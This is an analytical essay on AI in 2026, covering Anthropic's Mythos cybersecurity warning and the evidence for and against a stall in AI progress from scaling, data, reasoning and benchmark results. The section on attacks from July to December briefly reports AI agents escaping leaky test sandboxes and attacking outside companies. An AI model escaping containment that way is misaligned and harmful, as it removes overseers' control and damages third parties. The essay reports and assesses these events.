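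Anthropic's partners said they had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software, a total that outsiders can't yet check. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. But in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools the project had used before.

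Epoch AI also counted publicly registered flaws at 21 large organisations. High and critical ones were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. This rise is weaker evidence for Mythos Preview than it looks, because the organisations had also just received a large amount of free searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI concluded that the leap in finding flaws was uncertain, and that the model's clearer advantages over its predecessors were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. A test that gave several models the same code and budget, then counted the confirmed flaws each one found, could resolve much of the uncertainty.

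The update also showed that AI was finding dangerous flaws much faster than people could repair them, a problem the April announcement had mentioned only in passing. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, and they had fixed 75. Anthropic pointed out that many fixes were still to come, since maintainers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write repairs fast enough.

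### The government takes the warning seriously

In June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which was still restricted, and Fable 5, which it sold to the public. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had retrained to refuse harmful requests. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic responded by switching both off for every customer.

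Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order. The letter argued that models like Mythos were "quite good but not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos said that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs and did especially well at writing exploits, but was no "unbeatable cyber God". He thought that Anthropic had partly brought the order on itself by exaggerating how far ahead the model was. Stamos works for an AI security start-up, which presumably has an interest in access to good models, but his view of Mythos is close to Epoch AI's.

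The warning helped persuade a government to take two new products off the market, so it failed badly as marketing. This doesn't reveal the motive for the warning, because Anthropic may not have expected such a reaction in April, but it does weaken the theory that companies can safely use fear to sell. The interruption was temporary, and by 6 October Anthropic was offering security professionals three levels of access to its models, including Mythos 5.1.

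The speed of the public release gives sceptics a better argument. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such models. Three weeks later Fable 5 was on sale. The company may have finished the safeguards in that time, or it may have overstated in May how hard they were to build. Outsiders who haven't seen its internal tests can't tell which.

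### Attacks from July to December

Starting in July, AI agents that companies were testing got out of their test environments and reached the systems of outside companies. In the most famous case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The April warning was about criminals and hostile governments using AI, so these incidents don't directly confirm it, but they do show that AI agents could reach real companies as well as simulated ones.

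*I think he's completely deluded* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun, in an interview with Fortune, blamed the incidents on leaky sandboxes, meaning test environments that were supposed to be sealed off and weren't. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, described the security culture inside frontier labs as that of a "grad student lab" in an interview introduced in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*. Both men may well be right about the carelessness, but the incidents also required a capable agent. A chess program in the same leaky environment wouldn't have attacked anybody. Warnings about AI have usually been about the combination of a careless company and a capable agent.

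Security workers came to call the worst stretch of the following months "Black October". According to Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe*, AI was uncovering flaws faster than many organisations could fix them. Some of the flaws were in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. A headline in Business Today's *Things will “get a lot worse* indicates that the Indian government planned a high-level review after a scare involving PHP and eMudhra, a company that issues digital certificates.

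Business Today also reports that Anthropic's security chief, Clinton, said in October that his August forecast had come true. He had predicted a "vulnerability tsunami" within a few months that would leave too little time to repair critical infrastructure. He told security managers to ask their boards for help, "Not for AI, for the basics," which would be odd advice if an AI company were trying to sell its products. Many people answered that companies like his were making the threat worse before the defences were ready. This is a stronger criticism than the charge of marketing, because it accepts that the danger is real.

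People were also using AI in attacks. Big Technology lists a 26-year-old accused of hacking several South Korean banks using a Chinese open-source tool and Anthropic's Claude Code. A separate group used models from Anthropic, SpaceX and Moonshot AI against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America, and obtained passwords and hidden ways back into the systems. No attack had brought down a major institution. Much of this information comes from the AI companies, which have a stake in the matter and warrant the usual caution, but a company gains little by announcing that criminals use its product.

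On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found that the methods were not new, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. It said ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen.

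Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, Nippon.com reported, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about eight times the daily rate in spring. However, AI is only suspected of playing a part in many of the breaches, and a single flaw in popular software can produce hundreds of reports at once. On 5 December, according to Newsweek, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The warning did not include how often the attackers got into the systems they targeted.

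Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, had objected to some of the alarm in September. *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), on his MalwareTech blog, disputes security vendors' claim that AI lets attackers move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. WannaCry infected millions of systems by itself, without any AI, and the defences that work against fast attacks are old ones. The British agency's advice in November was consistent with this. Hutchins is persuasive about speed and what vendors want to sell. His argument has less force against the April warning, which was mainly about how many flaws attackers could find and how little skill they would need to use them.

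### Thirty years of cyber-doom

The oldest objection to these warnings is that people have been predicting a digital catastrophe since the 1990s. Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, studied these predictions in *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, a paper from about 2011. Cyber-doom scenarios are hypothetical stories in which a cyberattack makes essential services collapse, along with the economy or even civilisation. Lawson argued that some security advocates told such stories out of frustration, because they thought frightening people worked better than reasoned discussion of strategy. The stories did help put computer security on politicians' agendas, long before there were any frontier AI labs.

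Warnings of cyberwar go back decades. *AI and Cyber*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, begins with two RAND Corporation analysts who announced in 1993 that "cyberwar is coming". In *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?*, Ciaran Martin (2025), who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recalls a US defence secretary's warning of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" and a 2010 cover of *The Economist* that showed a city skyline under attack. He concludes that the online world has been full of harm but that the predicted global catastrophes haven't happened.

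Lawson has applied the objection to AI in 2026. He points to thirty years of failed predictions and complains that reports of attacks don't make clear what AI contributed. That complaint is justified for much of the autumn's evidence. "AI-enabled" can describe an attack that a model planned and carried out, or one in which a criminal asked a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email. Neither Japan's figures nor the FBI's phrase distinguishes between the two.

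Like the crying-wolf argument about GPT-2, the argument from past failures counts mainly against people who thought a disaster was likely. If the chance of a catastrophic attack had been 10 per cent a year, the chance of thirty years without one would have been about 4 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it would have been about 40 per cent. The record also comes from a period when attackers had to find flaws and write exploits by hand.

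Saxe's *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* gives a better reason for scepticism, because it explains why the catastrophes didn't come. Saxe argues that attackers want money or political results and choose the easiest way to get them. Criminals have had nearly free AI tools for some time but have adopted them only gradually. Turning a new flaw into a profitable attack takes far more skill and equipment than sending more fraudulent emails. On this view, a model that finds thousands of flaws won't lead to thousands of attacks.

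The autumn's attacks partly support his view. Those the British agency described used familiar methods, so they didn't depend on exotic exploits. But attacks rose sharply within a few months, faster than a gradual uptake of AI would suggest. Automated tools may also be making the equipment and skill easier to acquire.

Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, because it is good at detection and poor at deception. Anthropic also expects defenders to win eventually, but it worried about the period before they repair old software, and that period was clearly not over by December.

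### Which of the April claims held up

The central factual claim was true. Mythos Preview found serious, previously unknown flaws in important software, in roughly the numbers Anthropic had given. It was also far better than earlier models at writing exploits, according to the institute's tests and Epoch AI's index, so LeCun was wrong to dismiss the whole affair as delusion. Anthropic also correctly predicted that such abilities would spread quickly. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Newport had quoted as saying that nobody needed Mythos to find these flaws, wrote in May about a deluge of flaws that AI models were finding and exploiting. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, thought that adapting to it would be hard and unavoidable, which is consistent with his doubt that Mythos was special.

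Anthropic inflated some of the rest. One of the three leading examples in its announcement about severe flaws was a flaw it didn't consider critical, and its model overrated the severity of more than a quarter of the flaws people checked. Anthropic wrote of a "leap" in both finding and exploiting flaws, but the improvement in finding them was probably smaller than that implied. Newspapers then exaggerated further. Friedman's claim that every criminal would be able to hack any major infrastructure went well beyond the announcement, and nothing like it had happened eight months later.

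Other questions remain open. The institute's first test couldn't show whether Mythos Preview could get into a well-defended company. Nobody outside Anthropic can measure how much the restriction helped, because that depends on what attackers would have done with the model in April. The partners got a head start on repairing their own software, but by autumn criminals had cheaper models to work with. Public evidence also can't show how much of the autumn's rise in attacks was due to AI, or to models as capable as Mythos.

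The Mythos warning was largely correct, somewhat exaggerated and commercially useful. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, rejects the case for existential risk but argues that society is even less prepared for cyberattacks than for pandemics. It notes that the insurance market Lloyd's has refused since 2022 to cover severe government-backed attacks, because the losses could exceed what insurers can pay. Investigators could narrow the remaining disagreement by publishing which model the attackers used in each major incident, and for which steps.

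## Why progress was expected to stall, and what became of each limit

*4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) attributed progress to more computing power, more data and better algorithms, the methods developers use to train a model. Sceptics have predicted that extra computing power would improve models less and less, that developers would run out of text, and that language models would never learn to reason or stop inventing facts. Others expect investors to give up first. Several of these limits turned out to be real, but developers kept finding other ways to improve models.

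### Diminishing returns from scaling

Pre-training is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers score it, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". They give the model the first three words and take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss is the average of this value over every token in a text the model hasn't seen before, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40 per cent would have a loss of 0.92, which would fall to 0.69 at 50 per cent.

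In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss falls along a power law as developers add computing power, roughly

loss = k × C^(−0.05),

where C is the computing power and k is a constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11 per cent. The next tenfold increase cuts 11 per cent of what remains and costs ten times as much.

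| Computing power | Loss, compared with the start | Total cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.00 | none |
| 10× | 0.89 | 11% |
| 100× | 0.79 | 21% |
| 1,000× | 0.71 | 29% |
| 1,000,000× | 0.50 | 50% |

This table can suggest that progress will stall, because halving the loss takes a million times the computing power and nobody can multiply a budget by ten many times over. But it also persuaded companies to spend more. The law had held across many orders of magnitude, so they could predict roughly what a bigger model would score before they paid for it. Sam Altman drew the optimistic conclusion in an essay quoted in Notes From the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" behind it, but that the value of extra intelligence rises much faster than the intelligence itself.

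Both readings depend on how useful a cut in loss is, which the power law does not describe. Notes From the Circus objects that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in equal steps. That is a fair objection to Altman's formula, and it applies equally to sceptics who assume that an 11 per cent cut in loss means an 11 per cent better product.

OpenAI later published figures that bear on the question. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the loss of the company's models on a fixed set of test data, taken from its own code. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, scored about 0.99. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could usefully reason step by step. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Put as the typical probability that each model gave the right token, these scores come to about 37, 40 and 47 per cent. If the 2020 exponent applied to OpenAI's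 code, going from 0.91 to 0.76 through computing power alone would take about 37 times as much of it. (That is only a sense of scale, since the exponent comes from other text and older methods.)

So improvements that look small on the loss scale have come with large changes in what models can do. Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The link between loss and ability may also be weaker than the list suggests, because later stages of training were improving at the same time. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that lower loss alone explains the jump in mathematics.

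### Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, when OpenAI's best-known model was GPT-3. He argued that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, so better prediction need not bring what he called genuine comprehension. He also argued that the scaling laws, unlike gravity, are only observed regularities and might stop holding, as Moore's Law, the long trend toward denser computer chips, arguably had. He repeats these two main points in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025).

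The response was mostly mockery. Altman wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." Yann LeCun, who is now himself sceptical about scaling, joked that not even cars with AI driving assistance were hitting walls.

GPT-4 arrived a year later and was much better than GPT-3, so the essay's title was wrong as a near-term forecast. Marcus was right about the nature of the laws, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the same comparison with Moore's Law in late 2024. Marcus's opponents were overconfident too. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Over the next four years, developers had to change their methods considerably to keep models improving.

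### The disappointments of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the biggest new models were falling short of their makers' expectations. According to The Information, OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests heavily in AI, said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". They had strong financial reasons to say the opposite, which made the reports hard to dismiss.

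Marcus concluded in February 2025 that pure scaling had failed, citing Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as one example. Musk had promised "the smartest AI on the earth", and Grok 3 had used 15 times the computing power of Grok 2, but it still gave Marcus an account of an earthquake in Billings, Montana, that had never happened. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.05, 15 times the computing power should cut loss by only about 13 per cent, so Grok 3 was roughly what the law would lead one to expect, though it fell short of Musk's advertising.

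OpenAI released Orion that same month as GPT-4.5. Its significance became much clearer in December 2026, when Kaplan, by then chief science officer of Anthropic, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the numbers.

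| Model | Released | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o, so extra pre-training still helped. But o1 and o3 improved far more with almost no change in loss. OpenAI had trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and had taught them to write out their working at length before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The leaks of November 2024 were therefore accurate about pre-training but misleading about AI as a whole, since the first reasoning model had already been on sale for two months.

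GPT-5, released in August 2025, caused a second wave of disappointment. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a long post from Second Thoughts, was drafted before the launch and needed almost no changes afterwards, which it cited as a sign of "how uneventful GPT-5 is". Marcus called the model underwhelming. GPT-5 chose automatically whether to think at length about a question, and many users reported that it often chose badly. The name also led people to expect a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but they had already seen much of the improvement in o1 and o3. On Epoch AI's capability index, a combined measure, the best models had been gaining 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning training.

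The sceptics were right that pre-training had slowed. Going by OpenAI's own figures, thezvi points out that it hardly improved between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The Stanford summary with the line "scaling is hitting limits" came out on 10 November 2026, nine months after the three-year slowdown had ended.

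OpenAI attributes the change in pace mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to AI's help with the research, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A LessWrong commenter gives another explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), saying that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. On that account, the flat stretch reflected one company's engineering trouble and the steep stretch is partly catching up, so neither is a good guide to the long run.

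The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits its test set is small. The company also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected comparison could hide real progress in those years. As evidence against Ord's suspicion, Microsoft's own base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set with the same tokens, close to an OpenAI model from 2026. Two companies have now reached scores well below GPT-4.5's.

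### Running out of text

A bigger model needs more text as well as more computing power, and the supply of human-written text is limited. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would probably use up the supply of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised this, estimating that public human text came to about 300 trillion tokens and that models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if the trend continued. They changed the date because developers had learned to filter ordinary web pages well enough to train on them, and to train on the same text more than once.

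Filtering has mattered a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the public training recipes and public text collections of 2019 to 2025. By 2025, better data let a model reach the same test results with a twelfth of the computing power, and better model designs let it do so with a little over a quarter. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 44. Patel and Han warn that their tests were easy and that data quality may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb poor text as well as good.

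This study makes the data limit look more serious in one way, because if curation has been the main source of progress in pre-training, that progress can't go on forever with a fixed stock of text. As Patel and Han put it, "We're not generating more internet." They have no particular reason to expect a stall, but say that whether one happens depends on how far AI-written text can replace human-written text, which they didn't test.

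The best-known evidence that model-generated text can't replace human text is the "model collapse" result that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2024. They trained a language model on real text, then trained each of several successive models on the output of the one before. The later models first lost the rarer parts of the language and then became incoherent. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

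Collapse happens because each model learns from a limited sample of the previous one's output. Suppose one sentence in a hundred uses some unusual construction and the next model is trained on 100 sentences. There is about a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the construction, and then the next model can't learn it or pass it on. Over many generations, only the most common patterns survive. Mistakes also build up, because each model learns the previous one's errors.

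Many people took this as a forecast that AI text on the web would damage future models, and that text has spread, to about a quarter of web pages by August 2026 by Visokay and colleagues' estimate. But Shumailov's team mostly replaced the old data with new output at each step. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that errors stay bounded when developers keep the original human text and add generated text. AI companies still have their old collections. The fall in loss during 2026 suggests that no collapse was under way, though OpenAI measured this on code, and a model could get better at predicting code while getting worse at rarer kinds of prose.

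Developers meanwhile found a training method that needs much less new human text. Pathways AI's *Glimpses of AI Progress* describes the recipe that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its R1 model in early 2025. A model tries many solutions to problems with a known answer, such as sums or programs that must pass a test, and developers reward it when the result is right. It learns habits like checking its work and abandoning bad ideas. The training material is all generated, but unlike in Shumailov's chain of models, an outside check removes wrong answers before the model learns from them.

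In *How Does Claude 4 Think?* (2025), Sholto Douglas, who worked on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told Patel that the technique "has finally worked", but that researchers had shown this conclusively only for competitive programming and mathematics. Marcus had made the same observation that February and drawn a gloomier conclusion. He wrote that maths and code have plenty of answers that a machine can verify, but the open-ended real world doesn't.

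He was right about where the gains would come first. Even in November 2026, METR acknowledged that the speed-up it found in its study of Anthropic might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade, according to Chan and Huamani's summary in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Still, software and mathematics are a large part of the work people hoped or feared AI would do. Pathways AI also noticed that R1's habits carried over to writing stories, where it reasoned in much the same style.

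### Whether language models can reason

LeCun has long argued that language models are doomed because they write one token at a time, and each token has some chance of being a mistake that leads the rest of the answer astray. If that chance is 1 per cent, a 100-token answer has a 37 per cent chance of being free of mistakes, and a 1,000-token answer has almost none.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if the model can't go back and fix a mistake. Suppose it catches 99 out of every 100 errors by rereading its work or running a test. The chance of a lasting mistake then falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent a step, and a 1,000-step answer is right about 90 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why training models to check their own work helped so much with long tasks.

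The most discussed criticism of reasoning models came from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues in June 2025, tested the models on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small puzzles but failed almost completely past a certain size. They did no better when given the solution method, and this is the result that most suggests they were doing something other than reasoning.

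Critics soon found problems with the tests. A tower of 15 disks takes 32,767 moves (2^15 − 1), so a model that had to list every move would run out of space. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the researchers had marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. When a critic asked for a short program that prints the moves instead, the models generally wrote a correct one. Those objections don't explain every failure, because the models also made mistakes on short, solvable river-crossing puzzles.

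The part of the Apple result that has held up is that a language model working alone is bad at carrying out thousands of mechanical steps without a mistake. Most people are too, and like people, a model can write a program to carry out the steps. The result has little bearing on what an AI agent with tools can achieve, and companies now sell such agents.

Giving models more time to reason also helped. In late 2024 Nadella called extra reasoning time the next thing to scale. Marcus agreed that it would help for a while but thought it was "probably not enough to rescue" generative AI, partly because it was expensive and the answers still had errors. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that the early reasoning models improved with more computing per task only up to the largest amount developers had used in training. Some newer ones keep improving well beyond that, so a user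 willing to pay can get a better result than the model ever produced during training.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000. Anyone who still says these systems can't reason must mean a kind of reasoning that isn't needed to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Philosophers can defend that meaning, but it no longer supports a forecast about what the systems will be unable to do.

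Marcus can claim some credit for this. For years he has recommended combining neural networks with classical software that follows exact rules, and a language model with a proof checker verifying every step is close to what he asked for. His opponents can answer that the neural network produced the ideas, and that nearly all the improvement since 2022 has been in the neural network.

### Invented facts

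The sceptics have a better record on hallucinations, the invented facts that language models state with confidence. Marcus predicted that more scaling would not get rid of them, and they persisted in GPT-5 and in models with web access. In early 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt found serious fabrications in the output of OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports.

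Researchers at OpenAI suggested one cause of hallucination in September 2025. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 per cent chance of guessing a birthday correctly scores an average of 0.2 points by guessing, so training toward those tests rewards guessing. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would score an average of minus 0.6, and "I don't know" would be the better answer. On this view, hallucination depends a good deal on how developers grade models, and they could reduce it without abandoning language models.

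Checking models' output has so far reduced errors more than any change to the models themselves. Lean immediately rejects a false step in a proof, and a program that calls a nonexistent function won't run, but a false date in a biography produces no error message. The same model can therefore be reliable at proving theorems and unreliable at describing a person's life, which is one reason sceptics and enthusiasts with different jobs report such different experiences.

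### Better algorithms

Kaplan's 2020 paper did much to start the race to scale up AI models, but in December 2026 he wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which was usually less than outsiders had guessed.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more computing power without contradicting the statement. Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for efficiency, although the disclosure weakens its case for rules based on computing power, which would miss many of its own models.

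METR's study supports Kaplan on the main point. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. They confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the cause and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted parts of the report, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

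Researchers find good algorithms by running experiments, however, and these use a great deal of computing power that doesn't count toward any model's training total. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have expanded its experiments as AI made its researchers more productive. Allowing for that cuts the share of the speed-up due to AI from about 80 per cent to under 50. Kaplan agrees that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

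The slogan "scale is all you need", which Marcus says people printed on T-shirts, has not held up. In February 2025, Stanford's language-processing group read an OpenAI announcement as an admission that simply making everything bigger was no longer working. Marcus wrote that month that scaling might be part of the solution but that reliable AI would "likely need genuinely new ideas". Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is an old idea that researchers finally got to work at scale, so it is debatable whether it counts as genuinely new. Either way, Marcus was right that the approach would have to change, but wrong to expect only mild improvements until it did.

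### Money and electricity

The bubble argument doesn't require any technical limit. Marcus estimated in February 2025 that investors had spent about half a trillion dollars on the belief that scaling would produce human-level AI. He argued that because every company knew much the same methods, they had to compete on price, and many would never earn back the money. He predicted "a major correction, possibly soon", and at the end of 2025 he predicted that people would remember it as the peak year of the bubble.

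Ed Zitron added that the technology giants were pushing AI out of desperation because they had run out of ways to grow. Luu checked this against their accounts. In 2025 revenue rose by 22 per cent at Meta, 17 per cent at Microsoft and 15 per cent at Google's parent company, and it grew faster at all three in the first half of 2026. These figures refute Zitron's claim about the giants, but they are weaker evidence about the AI laboratories, which don't have an advertising business to fund them.

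A market crash and a stall in AI progress can happen separately, because a crash depends on what investors expect to earn and a stall depends on what researchers can build. The dot-com crash of 2000 ruined many companies while internet use kept growing, and a firm whose model had stopped improving could still make money by selling it cheaply for years. In November 2026, according to thezvi, the stock market fell so sharply that President Trump intervened, in the same weeks that Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis.

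A long shortage of money could still slow the research. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, where the labour can come from people or AI. If a crash halved the computing power available for experiments and changed nothing else, progress would slow by about 27 per cent, which is a serious loss but not a halt. In the AI winters, governments and companies also dismissed the researchers, so the damage was greater than cutting equipment alone would have caused.

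Electricity is a harder limit, since a company can't use power stations that haven't been built. Epoch AI estimated in August 2024 that power and chip supply would probably allow a single training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, about 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 needed less than a two-thousandth of the 2030 figure.

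## What measurements of AI capability and economic effect show

If AI progress had stalled, new models would score no higher than old ones on tests that still had room for improvement, and if it were slowing, the gains would shrink each year. But scores can also level off or rise more slowly because a test is running out of hard questions. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, an exam covering subjects from law to chemistry. Leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 per cent on it since 2024, and the differences between them could be noise, so anyone who followed only MMLU would think that AI stopped improving two years ago.

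### Exams and forecasting contests

Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, helped write a much harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam. Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 and reported a best score of 8 per cent on the full set of questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 reached 44.7 per cent in spring 2026. Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model on 9 November 2026. Fable 5.2 could use software tools and the models in the 2025 paper could not, so tools may account for some of the gain.

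Published exam questions can also end up in a model's training data, as Marcus suspected had happened with his old tests. A forecasting contest avoids this problem because nobody can train a model on an event that hasn't happened yet. Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots. In spring 2025 the professionals led by about 20 points per question on the site's scoring system. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that they led by 0.26 points on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie.

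That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI did not improve in 2025. However, the gap was already about this small in spring 2026, and the bots had not pulled ahead by summer. Their performance may be levelling off near that of the best people, or there may be a limit to how well anyone can predict events a few months away.

### METR's time horizon

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress expresses a model's ability as the length of a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes people, not how long the model can work. When the model succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

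METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Most of the tasks involve programming, machine learning or computer security, and a program can check the result. Each AI model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

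chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR also uses the curve to find the 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed four times out of five. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the figures as of October 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon |
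|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. METR (2026) calculated in January that the best horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The doubling time would have lengthened if progress had been stalling, but it shortened.

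The table also shows that a long 50 per cent horizon is less impressive than it sounds, because horizons at higher success rates can be much shorter. Opus 4.6 had more than twice the 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.5, but its 80 per cent horizon was only 70 minutes, up from 49. Applying the formula to Mythos Preview's two figures gives a b of about 0.8, which would put its 99 per cent horizon at between three and four minutes. This is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent figure because measuring one would take many more short tasks. A business that sends a model's work straight to customers needs close to 99 per cent reliability.

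### Can anyone trust the METR graph?

In an article about Zitron, Luu remarks in passing that METR's benchmark "isn't meaningful" and that people would do better to rely on their impressions than on a misleading analysis. Luu gives no argument for this, but other critics have made detailed objections.

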